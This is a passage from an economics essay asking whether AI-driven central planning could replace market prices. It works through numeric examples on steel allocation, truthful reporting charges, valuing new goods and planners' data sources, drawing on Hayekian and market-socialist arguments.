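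Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation can weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills. In the example with *λ* at 2, a manager gets 4 for an extra hour under central ownership instead of 5, and so has less reason to learn about the neighbourhood. If a planner copied everything that café managers know this year, fewer of them might bother to learn anything next year.

### What has already moved to head office

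Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 its system was generating each shop's replenishment orders automatically.

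Large chains have also grown at the expense of small ones. The four biggest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have more than 40%. In other industries too, firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow.

This fits the model but doesn't test it closely. A large chain can also buy more cheaply, and a firm may invest in computers because it is already growing. Much of the change came before modern AI, and none of these chains stopped using market prices as it centralised. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also mention a 2025 experiment in which a language model ran a small online shop and made no profit, though they expect later versions to do much better.

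Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several forces that could keep decisions local. Some skills depend on touch or on reading a face. Rare situations leave little data to learn from, and some people's tastes are too unusual to predict. A machine on the spot can react before a signal could travel to a distant computer and back. Privacy law can prevent a company from pooling data, competition law can stop it from buying its rivals, and people may want a human judge or doctor. They expect the purely technical obstacles to shrink as AI improves, whereas the legal ones depend on what governments decide.

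Pirrong's example of knowledge beyond AI's reach is how much a person values free time compared with more goods. A program might predict which car someone will buy, but the value they place on free time is private and can change from day to day. A planner could still estimate it by letting people choose their hours at a given rate of pay. A wage is a price, though, so this solution keeps one of the prices that full planning would remove.

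On the supply side, Pirrong points out that machines break and workers find better ways to use them, and concludes that AI can't keep up because it is "bound by history". That is too strong for breakdowns, which a sensor can report within seconds. The argument works better for improvements, because workers often discover them only after using a machine for months. Until then a central office has nothing to collect, and afterwards it depends on workers being willing to report what they found.

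### Requests that cost nothing

Soviet managers ordered more inputs than they needed. Charging managers for each request can give them less reason to do this. Suppose a planner has three lots of steel to divide between a kettle factory and a rail works.

| Lot received | Value to the kettle factory | Value to the rail works |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 |
| Second | 4 | 7 |
| Third | 1 | 2 |

The best plan gives one lot to the kettle factory and two to the rail works, for a total of 26. If requests are free, the kettle factory can claim a second lot is worth 8. The planner then gives it two lots. The kettle factory gains 4, the rail works loses 7, and the total drops to 23.

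Suppose the planner charges 5 per lot of steel. The kettle factory asks for one lot, because a second is worth only 4 to it, and the rail works asks for two. The planner has found the best plan by introducing a price, even though neither factory owned the steel or sold it to the other.

The planner still has to find the right charge. It could charge the highest request it refuses, which is 4 if both factories are honest. But the kettle factory can claim that a second lot would be worth nothing to it. The highest refused request is then the 2 that the rail works offers for a third lot, and the kettle factory pays 2 less for the same steel.

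Charging each factory for what the other loses removes this temptation. The kettle factory's single lot would have been worth 2 to the rail works, so the kettle factory pays 2. A second lot would cost it another 7. Neither factory, acting alone, can now gain by overstating or understating what the lots are worth to it. But the charge works only if the factory has to pay it. If the government covers the factory's losses, as Kornai observed in socialist economies, the factory can ask for all three lots.

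Streetwise Professor describes how the organisations that run many American electricity grids collect offers to supply power and bids to buy it, then use a program to work out which plants should run. The program does this separately for different places and for periods as short as five minutes. Streetwise Professor compares the arrangement to Lange's market socialism. It is good evidence that a central program can direct production in great detail when the participants' money depends on what they report. But plant owners still pay market prices for fuel and equipment, so the program doesn't have to discover what those are worth.

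### The planning dilemma

Ova argues that any central replacement for market prices must either fail to compute the plan in time or fail to get truthful data. Ova gives up much of the usual objection that computing the plan would take too long. The best theoretical bound cited in *Crisis without Collapse* implies that a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about six days for a plan with ten billion variables and no uncertainty. The calculation is harder when factories can only be built whole and future years are uncertain, but Ova rests the case mainly on the data. If reports are free, people exaggerate until the reports convey nothing, and Ova argues that "attaching a cost to reports reinvents the price".

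The steel example supports that step. But Ova's wider claim, that planners need people to face real budgets, follows largely from the assumptions. One of these is that some knowledge shows only in people's choices under a budget and never in what they report. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar assumption, that preferences become visible only through choice. The paper translates Mises's theory of action into formal logic and uses a computer to check that the axioms are consistent, but it leaves a proof that no program could solve the planner's problem to future research.

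Ova also relies on a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which applies to markets as well. Suppose a machine is worth 40 to its owner and 50 to a buyer, but neither knows the other's figure. If the owner asks for 55, hoping the buyer will pay it, the sale fails. The theorem shows that in general no rules can guarantee every worthwhile sale if both sides may walk away, both may hide what they know, and no outsider adds money. A government could avoid this limit by paying a subsidy or making people take part. The theorem therefore shows that private information makes worthwhile exchanges harder to achieve under any system, which is a weaker conclusion than Ova needs.

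A binding budget doesn't have to be in money. Feeding America's food banks bid with shares they can use only for food, and their bids are truthful enough for the organisation's purposes.

Under Sandbu's proposal, AI could watch what people do instead of asking them, but people can easily fake their behaviour when it affects what they receive. Amazon's ordering software uses page views to predict demand, and they are informative partly because customers gain nothing by inflating them. If a planner sent kettles to the towns with the most page views, residents would soon view the page repeatedly to get more kettles. The planner would do better with records that are hard to fake, such as electricity meter readings and the weight of lorries leaving a factory. Human Progress expects wider changes in behaviour too. Consumers might hoard or barter, and entrepreneurs who feared expropriation might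 invest less or leave, so the records would reflect people's efforts to avoid the planner as well as their needs.

Pirrong notes that private firms have the same difficulty. Employees know a great deal that their employers don't, and firms use accounting systems and pay schemes to draw some of it out. This suggests a planning office would struggle at least as much, though it also shows that large organisations can work reasonably well with imperfect information about their staff.

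The economist Saifedean Ammous thinks the discussion of knowledge is a distraction. In Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous debunking the AI can solve the socialist calculation problem nonsense* (2026), he argues that planning fails because nobody owns the capital, so nobody profits from a correct plan or bears the loss from a mistaken one. In his view, Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of people because everyone involved has property, while a minister in a small socialist country could not. This is a strong argument about motives, but it goes too far as an argument about calculation, because a planner who had all the data could compare steel with labour by calculating shadow prices. Most of the people who plan at Amazon are also paid employees who don't own the company, and the shareholders who bear the losses rarely choose where goods go.

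### Finding out what a new good is worth

Forecasting software predicts demand well for products with a sales history. But a company that invents a product needs to know whether enough people want it to justify the resources needed to make it, and asking them is a poor way to find out.

Suppose a silent kettle costs 8 more in materials and labour to make than an ordinary one. In a survey, 70 out of 100 shoppers say they would prefer the silent kettle. The shop then sells ordinary kettles at 10 and silent ones at 18, and only 12 of the 100 buy the silent kind. The other 58 who said they preferred it liked the idea, but not enough to give up 8 worth of other things. A planner who followed the survey would have spent an extra 464 on silent kettles for people who would rather have had something else.

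Boettke and Giguère, in *Markets and Machines*, conclude from such cases that prices are "outputs of a dynamic discovery process" and that no algorithm can collect them in advance. They are answering, among others, Alibaba's founder Jack Ma, who suggested that AI and big data could close the information gaps in planned economies, and the complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer, who wants to model the world economy with data from every business. APG, a Dutch pension investor, makes the same point with the iPhone in *AI and the upside-down world* (2026). Consumers weren't asking for one in 2006, and the extent of demand became clear only after Apple put it on sale. APG does grant that AI might work out how many shoes people need today.

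The line between known and new goods is less sharp than this suggests. A program might predict sales of the silent kettle fairly well from early sales of silent dishwashers, just as Amazon forecasts sales of a new laptop from those of earlier ones. It would have had much less comparable sales data for the iPhone when it launched.

Human Progress also claims that AI "can't discover what hasn't been imagined". The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against that, since OpenAI's models found new results. But a computer can check a proof on its own, whereas someone has to make a new kettle and offer it to people to find out whether they want it enough to give up other things for it.

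Knowledge about new production methods divides in a similar way. If engineers think they can make kettles with less steel and more labour, a pilot plant will show how many tonnes and hours the method takes, whoever owns the plant. Whether the method is worth adopting then depends on the value of steel relative to labour. A planner could use shadow prices to compare the two, if those prices were accurate.

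### Who decides what to try

Planners could run trials, and AI could propose far more of them than any country could afford. APG asks who would then decide which ideas to test, expand or abandon. In a market, many companies and investors decide separately, so an inventor rejected by one can try another.

Suppose each backer has a one in ten chance of seeing the merit in an unusual idea. An inventor who can ask 20 backers with independent opinions has an 88% chance of finding at least one who sees it, compared with 10% for an inventor who depends on a single office with equally clever staff. The 20 backers will also finance more bad ideas, but in a market, losses eventually stop those.

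Real investors are not so independent. Jayadev and Mason (2026) argue in *Green Energy, AI, and Planning* that finance already plans the economy. Their essay, written in May before Sandbu's article, is about how investment works under capitalism, not about letting AI do the planning. They say investors in Chinese solar panels and American data centres kept adding capacity without waiting for profits. Four technology companies were expected to spend over $1.5 trillion on data centres in a year, about a quarter of all American fixed investment. Jayadev and Mason cite the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who compared a loan to an entrepreneur with an order from the central office of a socialist state, because both give somebody the authority to use labour and materials.

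If the 20 backers in the example all followed the opinions of four leading investors, the inventor's chance would fall from 88% to 34%. Jayadev and Mason suggest that AI investment decisions in the United States may be even more centralised than those about solar panels in China, where local governments compete intensely. A state could copy that arrangement by giving 20 separate offices their own budgets and letting inventors approach any of them. The number of independent decision-makers therefore matters as much as whether they are public or private.

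The essay shows less about doing without prices, because an investor who builds data centres at a loss still pays market prices for chips, land and electricity, and is betting on what customers will pay later. The investor can use those market prices to work out how large the bet is. If the customers never come, the investor has less money for the next venture, whereas an office whose budget doesn't depend on results can repeat the mistake.

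### Would a planner run out of data?

Sandbu suggests that AI could learn about preferences and technology from the prices in vast numbers of transactions. Pirrong replies that if AI allocated the resources, "those transactions will never occur". Ova likewise argues that a planning model learns from choices people made under market prices, so abolishing those prices would cut off its supply of new examples. Ova presents this as an argument, not a theorem, and says it would be refuted by a way of revealing preferences that works without binding constraints.

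How much data disappears depends on what the planner takes over. If planning covers only producer goods, the planner loses the prices of steel and machine tools but can still see how many people buy silent kettles at a price of 18. If planning also covers finished goods, the planner loses that sales data too.

Price records from the last year of the market would help for a while. If a tenth of all products were replaced by new ones each year, those records would still cover 59% of products after five years and 35% after ten. But the recorded prices would become unreliable faster than products were replaced, because a price also depends on incomes and on what else is available.

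The planner would still have plenty of other information.

| Source | What it would still show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Stock and delivery records | What is running out, and where | How much harm the shortage does |
| Orders | What people ask for | What they would give up to get it |
| Factory sensors | How much steel and labour each method takes | How an untried method would perform |
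| Surveys | Opinions, including on things no shop sells, such as clean air | How people choose when the choice costs them something |
| Trials | How people choose among the options on offer | Anything the planner doesn't think of offering |

For routine deliveries, the first three may be enough. A planner would therefore still have data, but would lose the easily collected, continuous record of what people give up for what they get. Trials are the most direct way to replace that record.

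Suppose the planner offers some households a choice between a pair of shoes and extra coffee, and 60% choose the shoes over 2 kilos of coffee, 50% over 3 kilos and 40% over 4 kilos. The typical household therefore values a pair of shoes at about 3 kilos of coffee, which is the kind of weight that a linear program needs for its objective. Nobody has used money or traded anything. Ova could fairly answer that the offer is a binding constraint and that 3 kilos a pair is a price. But it isn't a market price, so such trials would show that planners can find these weights without markets but still need something very like prices.

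Comparing every pair among ten thousand goods would take about 50 million trials. Comparing each good only with coffee would reduce that to 9,999, but with a thousand households in each trial, people would still have to make about 10 million choices. That is feasible for a country, but the answers change as households acquire more shoes or run out of coffee, so the planner would have to keep repeating the trials. Shoppers produce the same kind of evidence every day without anyone organising it.

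Factories are harder to test. The planner could cut one factory's steel by 5 tonnes and count the lost output. If the factory makes 200 fewer kettles, a tonne of steel is worth 40 kettles there, and the planner can compare that with the loss at a rail works. But a manager who guesses the trial's purpose can slow production to make the steel look more valuable than it is. Testing many similar factories at once would expose some of this, because output would fall more where a manager held back, but the planner couldn't do that for a plant that is the only one of its kind.
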